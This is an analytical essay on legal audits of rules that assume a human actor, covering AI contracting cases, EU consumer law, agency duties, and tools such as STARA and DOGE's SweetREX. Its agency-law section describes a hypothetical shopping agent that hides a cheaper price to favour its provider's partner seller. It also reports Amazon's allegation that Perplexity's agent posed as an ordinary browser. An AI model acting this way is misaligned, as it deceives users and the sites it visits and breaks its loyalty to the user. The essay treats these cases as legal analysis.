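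Robotics Law Journal (2020) reports that Jonathan Mance, the only dissenting judge, wanted to adapt the rules on mistake to computers. According to Singapore Law Review, he would have let a court set aside a contract if the mistake would have been obvious to a reasonable person who knew the circumstances. On this view, B2C2 should not be better off for having replaced a human trader with a program, because a human offered 250 times the market price would have noticed the mistake.

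The majority reasonably rejected Quoine's proposal to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the deal, because both sides had chosen to trade automatically and had not bargained for a chance to check each trade before it became binding. Professional traders can fairly be held to that choice, but the argument is weaker against a consumer whose shopping agent accepts an absurd price.

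The majority's test also suits AI agents poorly. The majority thought it mattered that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. Its programmer had also written it for this kind of trading. The developer of a general AI agent may never have thought about ether, and the user may have typed only one sentence. The agent might recognise that a price is a mistake and accept it anyway, but if only human knowledge counts, nobody knew about the mistake. Mance's test and Article 8 of the model law avoid this problem because both depend on what a reasonable person would have known. But parties can opt out of Article 8, and Quoine's own terms described completed trades as "irreversible".

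### Is EU consumer law ready?

The European Law Institute's *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2023) audits the main EU consumer directives. The institute, an independent body that works on legal reform, assumed that consumers would use "digital assistants" to conclude contracts for them. It considered the law ready if consumers could use these assistants without losing any of their current protection, so the reviewers had to look for both barriers to using the assistants and loopholes in that protection.

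They proposed eight principles. An assistant's actions count as the consumer's, and the seller keeps all its usual duties. Sellers may not ban assistants without good reason, and both sides must disclose when they use one. The ban on manipulating consumers should extend to manipulating their assistants. Consumers must be able to change an assistant's settings, and its provider must disclose any preset limits and conflicts of interest.

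The table shows where a digital assistant puts each directive under strain.

| Directive | What it protects | Problem when an assistant buys |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Contract Terms (1993) | Consumers faced with standard terms they did not negotiate | Terms must be intelligible, but perhaps only software reads them |
| E-Commerce (2000) | Clear steps for ordering online, and a chance to correct input errors | The assistant may type correctly but choose the wrong product |
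| Unfair Commercial Practices (2005) | An informed decision, free from deception and pressure | A seller may deceive the software without misleading any person |
| Consumer Rights (2011), with later rules on financial services | Information before the contract, and a right to withdraw | The information may never reach the consumer |
| Sale of Goods, and Digital Content (both 2019) | Remedies for faulty products | The assistant is itself a product, and may get worse over time |

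The institute's verdict was the same for all of them: almost ready, with mostly minor adjustments needed.

Under the Consumer Rights Directive, an online shop must tell a consumer the total price and explain her right to withdraw, among other things, before the sale. Suppose a consumer in Vienna asks her AI assistant to buy a coffee machine. The shop puts the required information on its page, but only the assistant loads the page. If the law required her to see the information herself, she could hardly use an assistant. If it treated the assistant as a well-informed buyer, the shop could stop providing the information. The institute avoids both results by keeping the shop's duty unchanged and suggesting that shops also provide the information in machine-readable form.

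An AI assistant may overlook information it has read, such as a large delivery charge. The sale may still bind the consumer, because the assistant's actions count as hers. She may have a better claim against the company that supplied the assistant, under the rules on faulty digital products.

The directive also requires the order button to make clear that the buyer will have to pay. When software presses the button, no person sees this warning. It would serve its purpose better if she saw it when giving the assistant permission to spend money. The right to withdraw carries over much more easily. For most goods bought online, the 14 days start on delivery, when she can inspect the machine herself. But the right does not cover goods made to her specifications, so she could lose this protection too if the assistant orders an engraved machine.

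The "almost ready" verdict is less reassuring than it sounds because the reviewers left out national rules on mistake, the area of law that made *Quoine* difficult, and directives on particular contracts such as consumer credit and package holidays. They also relied on new design requirements for assistants to keep consumers in control. The European Law Institute followed the review with its *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, adopted in 2025. For companies, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted standard terms in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the institute has not yet approved them.

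### What a human agent would owe

The law of agency governs arrangements in which one person buys or sells for another. An agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares the duties of human agents with the way developers build AI agents.

The most important duty an agent owes a principal is loyalty. If a principal sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and the agent finds them for $9,000, the agent may not keep the difference. Principals cannot list everything an agent should do or avoid, and this duty covers much of what they leave out. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopper who asks an AI agent for an item costing less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at the higher price because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. The shopper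 gets what she asked for but never learns about the lower price.

This could easily happen, because companies that deploy AI agents commonly add hidden instructions to the user's request. Riedl and Desai point to the rules OpenAI published for its models in February 2025, which ranked the instructions of platforms and developers above those of users. They do not measure how often shopping agents favour particular sellers, so their argument shows only that disloyalty is possible.

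Human agents are also responsible for exceeding their authority. Someone who spends $150 on a delivery after being told to spend up to $100 may have to pay the extra $50. AI agents can overspend too, and one shopping bot paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. But an AI agent has no money of its own, so the user bears the loss unless a bank reverses the payment or the provider accepts responsibility.

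Agency law protects the other party to a deal by encouraging agents to disclose whom they represent. A human agent who hides that someone else is the real buyer can be personally liable on the contract. The threat of personal liability can't deter software in the same way. Riedl and Desai think online payment systems solve much of this problem, since a seller usually learns who will pay before it completes a sale. Those systems don't help a restaurant that takes free reservations. Bots book its tables and resell the reservations, and if nobody turns up, the restaurant may have no one to charge.

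Riedl and Desai want developers to train loyalty and disclosure into their agents. The European Law Institute asks for less loyalty. It considered requiring assistants to serve only the consumer but thought it more practical to make providers disclose conflicts of interest. Disclosure is easier to enforce, but people use shopping agents partly to avoid reading such notices.

The gap exists because the law treats software as a tool. The 1999 act's drafters called an electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it, which is a good way to make its contracts binding. But a tool owes its user no loyalty, so when a program replaces a human buyer, the principal must still honour the deals but loses the duties the human owed. A legislature could restore those duties by imposing them on the company that provides the agent.

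### Shops that expect human visitors

An agent also needs access to the shop's website. Online shops wrote their terms of use for human visitors, and many earn money from advertisements that an agent can ignore. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser whose agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary browser and broken computer fraud laws by continuing after Amazon told it to stop. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer has the same right to use the site as the customer.

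In March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, ordered Perplexity to keep its AI agent out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that the agent had entered the accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court temporarily suspended her order later that month.

Under the European Law Institute's principles, Amazon could not ban shopping agents without good reason, but Perplexity would have to identify its agent as an agent. American law has no such general rule, so much depends on whether the visit counts as the customer's or Perplexity's. Under the 1999 act, placing an order through the agent counts as the customer's own action, but in its case Amazon treats the visit that produced the order as Perplexity's.

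## Surveying whole bodies of law by public call and by language model

Four people could read all the federal trucking regulations, but no small team could read all of federal law. The U.S. Code, which collects the federal statutes, has about 33 million words, not counting agency regulations. Unlike a truck, which falls mainly under the rules for trucks, an AI agent that shops, files forms and moves money may come under almost any part of the law. An auditor who cannot read everything can ask the public which rules cause trouble, or have a language model do the first reading.

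### The White House request

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told its Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI. OSTP did so in a September notice in the Federal Register (2025), with responses due by 27 October. The request covered statutes, regulations, guidance, forms and administrative procedures in every sector.

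OSTP argued that most federal rules predate modern AI and often rest on assumptions about "human-operated systems". It named five:

- People make and document decisions, so others can trace the reasons back to a person.
- Legal responsibility rests with a person, or with an identifiable decision point in an organisation.
- People supervise the work, review it or intervene in it, as the rules prescribe.
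- Organisations collect, keep and share data in ways that don't involve the scale, reuse and training typical of AI.
- Regulators test and approve fixed products or human services, not systems that keep learning.

The last two items on OSTP's list concern older technology more than humans. For example, a procedure for approving one fixed version of a medical device works poorly for constantly updated software, whoever operates it. The list also omits most of the assumptions that caused trouble in the rules for trucks, drones and ships, such as those about hands, eyesight, sleep and being on board. OSTP did mention that transport standards were built for human drivers, but its list better fits software that makes decisions in an office.

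OSTP then sorted the barriers into five categories. In the table below, the first three examples come from earlier audits and court cases, and the last two from OSTP's notice.

| Category | Problem | Suggested remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory mismatch | The rule assumes a human, but flexible application could still achieve its goal | Waivers, exemptions, pilot programmes | Warning triangles for driverless trucks |
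| Structural incompatibility | The law depends on a human actor, and officials have no power to adjust it | New legislation or a comprehensive revision | The Patent Act's "individual" inventor |
| Lack of clarity | The law plausibly covers AI, but how to comply is uncertain | Guidance, standards, interpretive rules | A truck technician asleep in a moving vehicle |
| Direct hindrance | The rule targets AI itself | None specified | Guidance that stops federal workers using AI on their work computers |
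| Organisational factors | Agencies lack the skills, capacity or willingness to adapt | None specified | An agency that has the power to be flexible but is unaware of it |

Whether a rule is a mismatch or a structural incompatibility depends largely on who has the power to fix it. Suppose a rule requires a licensed person to sign every inspection report. If an agency wrote the rule and can grant exemptions from it, the rule is a mismatch. If the same requirement is in a statute that allows no exceptions, it is a structural incompatibility, and only Congress can change it. To classify a rule, an auditor therefore has to check the agency's powers as well as the rule's wording.

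A rule can also move from one category to the other, as the airworthiness requirement for drones did once Congress let officials decide which drones could fly without a certificate.

### Protections or hindrances

The request drew 793 comments. OSTP asked people to cite the exact provisions that caused them trouble, but some organisations disagreed about whether it was asking the right question. In its *Response to OSTP’s Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called the initiative critically important. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, asked OSTP to withdraw it.

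In *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, EPIC rejects the premise that existing laws hinder AI rather than serve as "a necessary protection for those affected by it". EPIC accepts that legislators passed many of these laws without thinking about AI, but takes this as a reason for more protection. It points to biased decisions on housing and jobs, and chatbots that harm children. It also argues that loosening the rules now would penalise companies that spent money complying with them and reward those that took shortcuts.

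The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a policy research centre, told OSTP that technology-neutral statutes already address most harms from AI. If so, an agency could remove a rule that obstructs AI without leaving people unprotected, because general laws, such as those against fraud and discrimination, would still apply. This argument is more convincing for harms that a victim can identify and sue over than for harms that the removed rule had been preventing.

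EPIC is right to criticize the questions, because all six are about barriers or ways around them and none is about what people would lose. The Volpe reviewers had at least made finding loopholes a secondary task. OSTP did ask how to change incompatible rules "while preserving regulatory objectives", and wrote that complete deregulation would not deliver the benefits of AI. EPIC's demand for withdrawal seems excessive, since some rules protect nobody when applied to a machine. For example, limits on driving hours serve no purpose for software that does not tire.

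A public call costs little and reaches people who know the rules from daily work. In Britain, a freight association noticed that the Law Commissions had forgotten loading offences. But nobody can tell what share of the problematic rules the 793 comments cover, because people report only the rules they know and care about.

Later changes in the rules are also hard to trace to the comments. Under the action plan, OSTP was to work with agencies on "appropriate action" after the request. Transport agencies have since proposed or granted the kind of relief OSTP described, but they were following up their own earlier audits or answering petitions from companies such as Aurora. OSTP had said it would not respond to individual submissions, so commenters have no direct way of learning whether it used their suggestions.

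### How STARA reads a legal code

Stanford RegLab, a university research group that works with governments, built the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) to search an entire legal code for every provision on a given subject. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues describe it in *What Is the Law?* (2025).

STARA first splits the code into its smallest numbered units and records each one's place in the hierarchy of titles, chapters and sections. It then merges short units and divides long ones to make passages of about 1,000 words. The researchers had found that passages under 100 words often lacked context, while those over 2,000 were too complex for the model to read reliably.

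Next, STARA adds the context that a lawyer would look up. One unit of the U.S. Code begins "Any efficiencies or cost savings achieved" and mentions a transfer of agencies to "the Corporation". On its own, this fragment doesn't require anyone to do anything. STARA attaches the headings above it, the definition of "Corporation" from elsewhere in the code, and the opening words of the sentence, which appear several lines earlier. With this context, a reader can see that the fragment is one item in a plan that the President had to send to Congress.

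The user describes what to look for, preferably with examples of provisions that do and do not qualify. A language model turns this description into detailed criteria. To save computing time, STARA normally uses a broad keyword filter to narrow the legal code to several thousand candidates, but the user can switch the filter off. A language model then uses the criteria to decide whether each candidate is relevant, and extracts any details the user wants, such as the penalty for a crime. The report gives each provision's citation, the decision and the model's reasons.

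### Precision and recall

Two figures describe how well a search works. Recall is the share of relevant provisions that the search finds, so an auditor misses rules when recall is low. Precision is the share of flagged provisions that are relevant, and low precision wastes the auditor's time on irrelevant ones.

Surani and colleagues tested STARA on three subjects for which people had already compiled lists.

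| Search | Items on the human list | New items found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that Congress requires | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

The new items are the most impressive result. In the 1980s, Justice Department lawyers spent two years trying to count federal crimes and could only estimate the total at about 3,000. The 2019 list that STARA extended was the most thorough available, but its compilers searched for set phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned" and missed crimes worded differently.

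The researchers calculated precision by checking 50 results for each subject, so 98 percent means one mistake in 50. With a sample that small, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 89 percent to nearly 100. They calculated recall against the human lists, which works only if STARA and the people who made the lists tend to miss different things. They acknowledge that both may tend to miss the same things, because both used keywords.

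STARA was also less reliable at extracting details than at finding provisions. It gave a complete and correct account of a federal crime and its penalty in only 76 percent of the cases checked. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) later tested it on a harder task, unemployment insurance law in all fifty states, and found it 92 percent accurate after allowing for provisions that government lawyers had overlooked.

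Other AI research tools did far worse on federal crimes. Of the three that Surani and colleagues tried, Google's Gemini Deep Research had the best recall, at 14 percent. These tools are designed to find and summarise some relevant sources, not to list every one. They have probably improved since early 2025, but an auditor should still measure a tool's recall before relying on it.

STARA's original tests covered statutes and city law, but most rules for cars, trucks and drones are agency regulations. According to Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, STARA now also covers the Code of Federal Regulations and the statutes of all fifty states.

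### San Francisco's unread reports

San Francisco's City Attorney started using STARA because nobody knew how many commissions the city had, although voters were about to decide whether to limit their number. Two city employees searched part of the city code by hand for about two hours. One found 21 of the 35 commissions known to be in that part, and the other found 30. STARA searched the whole code and 15,833 city resolutions in 20 minutes, and the computing cost 86 cents.

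The City Attorney's office then looked for outdated reporting duties. Ho, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) recount in *Code Rot* that STARA found 528 reporting duties, of which the city could amend 488 by ordinance. City attorneys asked the department responsible for each one whether it still produced the report and whether anyone used it. Some departments had not known about their duties. One duty was to report on progress in naming an airport terminal after Harvey Milk, and its deadline had passed in 2018. The Planning Department was not producing about half of its recurring reports and knew of no complaints. One report that it did produce overstated evictions by about 40 percent, and nobody noticed the mistake.

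The Board of Supervisors passed the resulting 362-page ordinance by seven votes to four in July 2026. Ho and colleagues count 174 reporting duties deleted or consolidated, but that figure matches the original proposal, and the supervisors had restored some reports before the vote.

Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, reports that the four opponents objected partly to the package's content and partly to its size. The ordinance cut the city's audits of its surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years, which one supervisor called a matter of civil liberties. Another, who had used Anthropic's Claude to understand the changes, agreed with the substance but thought that removing reports involved policy decisions too important to bundle together. The reports the board restored included one on domestic violence data from the police and the district attorney.

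STARA could find the duties to report on domestic violence and on newspaper racks, but the text of a code does not show which of them people still need. Ho and colleagues argue that deleting reports nobody reads does not reduce accountability. That is reasonable for the airport terminal but less certain for surveillance, because officials who must account for their use of cameras every year may behave better even if few people read the report.

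Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that the same group has since used the method to search 500 million words of state statutes, and that New York's governor drew on the work when ordering state agencies to remove outdated requirements.

### Tools that choose rules for repeal

Government agencies used software to find rules to cut before modern language models existed. The federal health department found nearly 300 broken citations with RegExplorer, a tool from the consulting firm Deloitte. Ohio used the same tool and repealed about 930 rules, but 517 of them governed lottery games that the state no longer ran. Ho and colleagues reasonably doubt that anyone needed AI to find those, since the lottery commission presumably knew which games it had discontinued.

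The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration set up to cut spending and regulation, proposed a much larger review of about 200,000 federal rules, with the aim of eliminating about 100,000. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* describes the proposal, summarising a Washington Post investigation. DOGE's AI tool had already produced decisions on 1,083 sections of regulations at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in under two weeks.

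Documents released in 2026 show how HUD staff were supposed to review the recommendations of a DOGE tool called SweetREX. The instructions, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), describe deletion as "the default case". Employees had to write three or four sentences of justification to keep a section that the tool had marked as unnecessary, but only one to delete a section that it had marked to keep. The tool applied nine criteria, including whether a rule had a clear basis in statute and whether its costs to private parties appeared to outweigh the public benefits.

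This default makes false alarms much more harmful, because a useful rule that SweetREX wrongly flagged could disappear if a busy employee did nothing. In San Francisco, a provision that STARA wrongly flagged took an attorney only a few minutes to read. The criteria also require difficult judgments, since no statute specifies how to weigh a rule's costs against its benefits.

One HUD employee told the Post that the tool had wrongly claimed in a couple of places that a regulation went beyond its statute, when the wording was correct. According to The Daily Beast, HUD replied that the aim was to add to its staff's judgment, not replace it. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reported that it was unclear whether HUD had repealed anything on the tool's advice. DOGE promised to cut the time spent on rulemaking by 93 percent, an estimate based partly on the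 assumption that officials needed about 36 hours to review 100,000 public comments. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that such reviews often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted quickly.

Ho and colleagues list problems with related tools. A demonstration of AI drafting at the Department of Transportation produced a notice of proposed rulemaking without the text of the proposed rule. A DOGE tool for reviewing contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. These examples don't establish an error rate, and Hariri and Ho (2025) warn in *AI for Statutory Simplification* that systematic evaluation of such tools is lacking.

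### A search for rules that assume a human

Suppose an auditor searches 10,000 provisions for rules that assume a human, and 400 of them do. A broad search misses 10 percent of the 400 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,600, while a narrow search misses 25 percent and wrongly flags 1 percent.

| | Broad search | Narrow search |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant rules found | 360 | 300 |
| Relevant rules missed | 40 | 100 |
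| Other rules wrongly flagged | 480 | 96 |
| Total for people to read | 840 | 396 |
| Recall | 90% | 75% |
| Precision | 43% | 76% |
| Reading time at ten minutes each | 140 hours | 66 hours |

The broad search wrongly flags only one in twenty irrelevant provisions, but these outnumber relevant ones by 24 to 1, so over half of what it flags is irrelevant. It still saves the auditor a great deal of time, since reading all 10,000 provisions would take almost 1,700 hours.

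The broad search is probably the better choice. It finds 60 more relevant rules for 74 more hours of reading. A false alarm wastes ten minutes, but a missed rule may go unnoticed until it stops a useful service or someone gets hurt.

In a real audit, nobody knows that 400 rules are relevant, so the auditor has to estimate how many the search missed. One way is to read a random sample of the rules it rejected. After the broad search, 40 relevant rules remain among the 9,160 rejected ones, so a sample of 500 would contain about two of them. Finding those two would show that the search had missed some relevant rules, but would give only a rough estimate of how many.

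At the precision and recall STARA achieved on federal crimes, the auditor would read only about 407 provisions and miss one relevant rule. But human assumptions are much harder to recognise than crimes.

### Assumptions without a keyword

Some human assumptions are easy to find because the rule contains a word such as "driver", "hand" or "awake". Others aren't signaled by any particular words. The FAA, for example, had to consult the rule's history to find that the duty to "see and avoid other aircraft" assumes a pilot on board. STARA would not have had that history, because the context it adds comes from the code itself.

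Keyword searches miss many relevant documents even when people know what they are looking for. Ho and colleagues cite a 1985 experiment in which such searches retrieved only 20 percent of them, because the searchers could not predict all the ways an idea might be worded. Keyword searches also return irrelevant passages, such as one in the car standards that mentions the "driver's side" of the vehicle only to specify where a label goes.

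A language model can recognise an idea in unfamiliar words, but it needs a clear description of what to look for. Lawyers can usually agree on whether a provision creates a crime, but it is much less clear whether a provision "assumes a human" in a way that matters, because nearly every old rule does in some sense. The precision and recall of the search would therefore depend on which auditor chose the 400 relevant rules.

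Surani and colleagues found that even a basic language model, without STARA's added context, identified 99 percent of the known federal crimes, but only 58 percent of what it flagged was correct. They think this is because provisions that create crimes are easy to spot but hard to distinguish from similar ones, such as civil penalties. They warn that in other searches, finding the candidates may be the harder part, as it probably is for implicit assumptions.

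An ordinary test could hide this weakness. Suppose 250 of the 400 relevant rules contain an obvious word like "driver" and the other 150 have only implicit assumptions. A search that finds 98 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second will find 335 rules, a recall of 84 percent. But if the auditor checks the search against an older list that people compiled by looking for the obvious words, the measured recall will be 98 percent, because the list leaves out the rules with implicit assumptions, including the 60 that the search missed.

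To avoid this, the auditor needs a test list that includes implicit assumptions, which people can compile only by closely reading a sample of the law. The auditor should also switch off STARA's keyword filter, because the provisions it removes never reach the model. This takes more computing time, but the extra expense is probably affordable, since a filtered search of San Francisco's laws cost less than a dollar.

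## What the audits have in common and where they differ

Existing audits are the obvious source for a test list, but their findings are hard to pool because each team decided for itself what to read, what to imagine the machine doing and what to record. The years in the table run from the end of each audit to the first general rule or model text that followed.

| Audit | What was read, and by whom | Operating concepts | Coding | Loopholes sought? | What followed | Years |
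|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, 2016 | 63 safety standards; a Volpe Center team | 13 | Flagged or not, in two scans | No | Crash-protection rule, 2022 | 6 |
| Trucks, 2018 | Federal trucking regulations; four reviewers | 7, with 6 variations | Flagged if impossible, unverifiable or pointless | As a secondary task | Waivers and an exemption, but no general rule | Over 8 so far |
| Drones, 2009 | Title 14; Embry-Riddle reviewers | None | Four categories, from "Clearly Applies" to "Does not Apply" | No | Part 107, 2016 | 7 |
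| Ships, 2021 | Safety treaties; volunteer IMO member states | 4 degrees of autonomy | Letters A to D, then a remedy | Partly, under letter C | Voluntary code, 2026 | 5 |
| Driving offences, 2022 | 71 offences and related law; the two Law Commissions | 2, with and without a user-in-charge | Dynamic driving or not, then who answers | Yes | Act of Parliament, 2024 | 2 |
| Personhood, from 1992 | The word "person" and its relatives; scholars, judges and officials | Imagined cases, such as an AI trustee | No common scheme | Yes, mainly the liability shield | Bans in four US states | Not comparable |
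| Consumer contracts, 2023 | Main EU directives; the European Law Institute | A digital assistant that buys | Tested against eight principles | Yes | The institute's own model rules, 2025 | 2 |
| Whole codes, 2025 | All federal rules; 793 public comments | None | Five categories of barrier | No | Nothing traceable | None yet |

### One word behind many findings

The trucking review shows most clearly how much can depend on a single definition. Its summary table checks nine issues against seven main operating concepts, which gives 63 cells. Perlman and colleagues marked 24 cells as no problem and 20 as a problem. The other 19 depend on how FMCSA interprets a definition or a statement of whom a rule covers, usually because of the word "driver". Of the 20 definite problems, 14 come from two issues, seat belts and general safety language, which are problems for every concept. Without those two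 issues, 25 cells show a definite or possible problem, and 19 of them depend on interpretation.

All three IMO committees had a similar problem with the word "master" in the ship treaties, and the word "person" causes it across whole legal codes. The British reviewers had less trouble because they sorted duties by what a driver has to do rather than by whom the text names.

Settling the definition leaves some problems unsolved. After the FAA decided that a drone was an aircraft, drone operators became subject to rules that nobody on the ground could follow. Perlman and colleagues likewise concluded that trucks with nobody on board would face some problems however FMCSA interpreted "driver". The remaining problems are fewer, but a letter of interpretation cannot remove them. Most involve a body or a place, such as a foot on a pedal or a person beside the cargo.

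### Exemptions or a new instrument

American transport agencies have relied heavily on exemptions, while the IMO wrote a code and Britain passed an act. This is partly because the FAA and FMCSA can each exempt a company from many of their own rules without asking another government. A flag state has some similar powers, but its ships call at other countries' ports. The shipping news site gCaptain sees the 2026 code as an admission that experimental approvals and deals with individual flag states could not go on indefinitely.

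An exemption lifts a duty, so it suits a rule that gets in the way, such as the one on warning triangles. It helps much less when the person who used to answer for a breach is gone. If Britain had only exempted people in self-driving cars from prosecution, nobody would have answered for the red light.

Exemptions can also be a stage on the way to a general rule, as the film companies' exemptions were for part 107.

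*Law Proofing the Future* argues that legislation aimed at new technology entrenches incumbents and suppresses experimentation. That may be true, but exemptions can also favour incumbents, since a company needs lawyers and test data to get one.

A new rule drafted around a goal can become outdated too. Bennett Moses imagines a rule that every car must be able to stop from a given speed within a given distance on a wet road. The rule treats existing types of brakes alike, but it would exclude a future car that had poor brakes but bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. Drafters can write the rule closer to its ultimate goal, but a duty to "act so as to preserve human life" would give a car maker almost no guidance.

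### From audit to rule

Reading the rules takes much less time than changing them. The Volpe team reviewed the car standards in about seven months, but NHTSA took six more years to amend the first group. The Congressional Research Service (2017) had warned that NHTSA's usual process would take many years, and that standards conceived then could be obsolete when they took effect.

FMCSA spent much of the delay in trucking on consultation. It held a public listening session in Atlanta in April 2017, according to its presentation (2019), and requested written comments in March 2018. It asked nearly the same question in May 2019, in *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2019), and consulted again in 2023.

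Britain was faster, probably in part because the Law Commissions gave ministers a complete scheme instead of a list of problems. Parliament can also make changes in one act that would take an agency several rulemakings. Even so, the full scheme will probably not operate until five years after the report. The binding ship code is due almost eleven years after the safety committee finished its review, which gCaptain calls a compressed timetable for shipping.

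Audits go out of date during these delays. The IMO has since dropped its four degrees of autonomy, so anyone reusing the 2021 letters would have to work out which kind of ship each one now applies to.

### What replaced the human

The next table compares the cases by human assumption. "Knowledge" covers what a person knows, intends or can judge. Where an assumption failed, the cell gives its replacement, or "open" if nothing settled has replaced it. A dash means the assumption held or the audits hardly discussed it.

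| Assumption | Cars and driving offences | Trucks | Drones | Ships | Contracts and personhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Passenger-seat standards for the left front seat | Beacons for triangles; cargo checks open | A remote pilot close enough to see the drone | A remote centre that counts as next to the bridge | — |
| Fatigue | No duty to watch the road until the car asks (UK) | Open | — | Rest rules for remote operators | — |
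| Senses | Open for mirrors and warning lights (US) | Open, for example for noticing worn brakes | Eyesight from the ground | "Situational awareness"; cameras unsettled | Machine-readable information (proposed) |
| Licensing | Authorisation of the system (UK); open in the US | Open | A remote pilot certificate | Qualifications equal to a seafarer's | — |
| Knowledge | — | Open | A knowledge test for the remote pilot | A human master, plus trials of the software | The programmer's knowledge (Singapore), or reasonable expectations (UNCITRAL) |
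| Punishability | Sanctions on the company (UK); notices to it (California) | — | The remote pilot | The human master | The owner or company behind the software |

Many of the replacements are other people. The pilot becomes a remote pilot, the officer on the bridge becomes an operator ashore, and the British driver becomes a user who must be ready to drive. Regulators have found it easier to apply an old rule to a new person than to write one for the machine. This works reasonably well when each machine has an attentive person with a reliable link to it, less well when one supervisor is responsible for ten trucks, and not at all when nobody is supervising the software.

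The trucks column has the most open cells because trucking rules cover so much of the driver's life that there was more to replace, and FMCSA has not yet said who will have to follow most of them.

### Would two readers agree?

None of the eight audits appears to include a published measure of how often its readers agreed. The trucking team was best placed to produce one, since two people examined each part closely. Agreement is unlikely to be high, because readers differ even on easier tasks. Commissions are much easier to recognise in a legal code than assumptions that the actor is human, yet when two San Francisco employees searched the same part of the city code for commissions, at least nine of the 35 appeared on only one employee's list.

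Suppose two reviewers each flag 200 of the same 1,000 provisions, and 120 of those are flagged by both. They agree on 84 percent of the provisions, but they would agree on about 68 percent if each had flagged 200 at random, because most provisions would get no flag from either. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is 0.5 here, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The team could report 120 barriers if it counts only the provisions both reviewers flagged, or 280 if one flag is enough.

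The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many rules both reviewers missed. Each reviewer found 120 of the other's 200 rules, or 60 percent. If every flag is correct and the reviewers' oversights are unrelated, there are about 333 relevant rules, and neither reviewer flagged 53 of them. The true number is probably higher, since both are likely to miss the same unspoken assumptions.

When two careful readers disagree about a provision, the provision may be unclear, rather than one of them being mistaken. On one definition Bennett Moses gives, the law is uncertain when reasonable lawyers are far from a consensus about what it requires, which is a matter of degree. A team that merges the readers' lists without recording who flagged what can no longer see which provisions they disagreed about.

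### Generous flags and willing sponsors

Perlman and colleagues flagged passages when in doubt. One passage, which they flagged for every concept, prohibits extra equipment that makes a truck less safe. They reasoned that an official might use it against a driving system that had not been tested rigorously enough. But the rule is arguably meant to keep such a system off the road, so counting it as a potential barrier makes the regulations look more obstructive than they are.

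Flagging rules generously makes sense in a first reading, but the total is misleading when people cite it without the conditions attached to the flags. For example, the Volpe team flagged 32 car standards, but only two were a problem for automated cars of conventional design.

The sponsor's aims affect what an audit misses. NHTSA (2016) promised in its policy statement to "eliminate obstacles" that might delay life-saving technology. In its *Request for Comments Concerning Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations*, FMCSA asked which rules might need to be "updated, modified, or eliminated". An agency can do those things only to existing rules, so a commenter worried about a protection that no rule mentions would have had to go beyond the question. EPIC had a similar complaint about the White House request.

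The case for deploying automated vehicles was respectable. The Congressional Research Service counted 37,461 deaths in motor vehicle crashes in 2016, nearly all caused by driver error, so delay could lead to more deaths if automated vehicles prove safer. FMCSA's aims also did not stop the Volpe reviewers from looking for loopholes.

How an audit defines success may matter more than who pays for it. Crootof and Ard describe a "permissive approach", which delays new regulation until specific harms look likely and serious enough. They consider it the common default, and complain that officials often adopt it without realizing they have made a choice. The European Law Institute also wanted people to be able to use the new technology, but it required that consumers lose no protection, so its reviewers looked for loopholes too.

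### Two scholarly typologies

Most of the audits' codes record whether a machine can comply with a rule, with less detail on why the rule no longer fits the machine. Bennett Moses sorts the legal problems that follow new technology into four kinds: a need for special laws, uncertainty, over- or under-inclusive rules, and obsolescence.

Obsolescence would be the most useful addition. A rule can become obsolete because people stop doing what it regulates, because the facts that justified it change, or because it becomes too expensive to enforce. An 1872 California statute, for instance, required courts to conclusively presume that the child of a wife living with her husband was legitimate unless he was impotent. That was reasonable when there was little better evidence of paternity. Blood tests later provided better evidence, and California changed the rule in 1980.

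Limits on driving hours are not yet obsolete. They are over-inclusive if they cover software, but human truckers still need them, so an exemption makes more sense than repeal. The limits would become obsolete if every truck drove itself with nobody on board. The trucking review flags burdens that add no safety, but that flag would not distinguish an over-inclusive rule from an obsolete one.

Crootof and Ard separate three kinds of uncertainty. Application uncertainty is about whether and how a rule covers a new case, normative uncertainty is about whether applying it serves the rule's purpose, and institutional uncertainty is about who should decide. Embry-Riddle's label "Clearly Applies" deals only with application uncertainty.

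Keeping these apart would explain some disagreements between readers. Crootof and Ard describe two people arguing about Uber, one asking whether its drivers are legally employees and the other whether treating them as employees is fair. Two auditors could likewise be answering different questions about a ship's look-out, one saying that a camera is not "sight" and the other that a camera would do the job.

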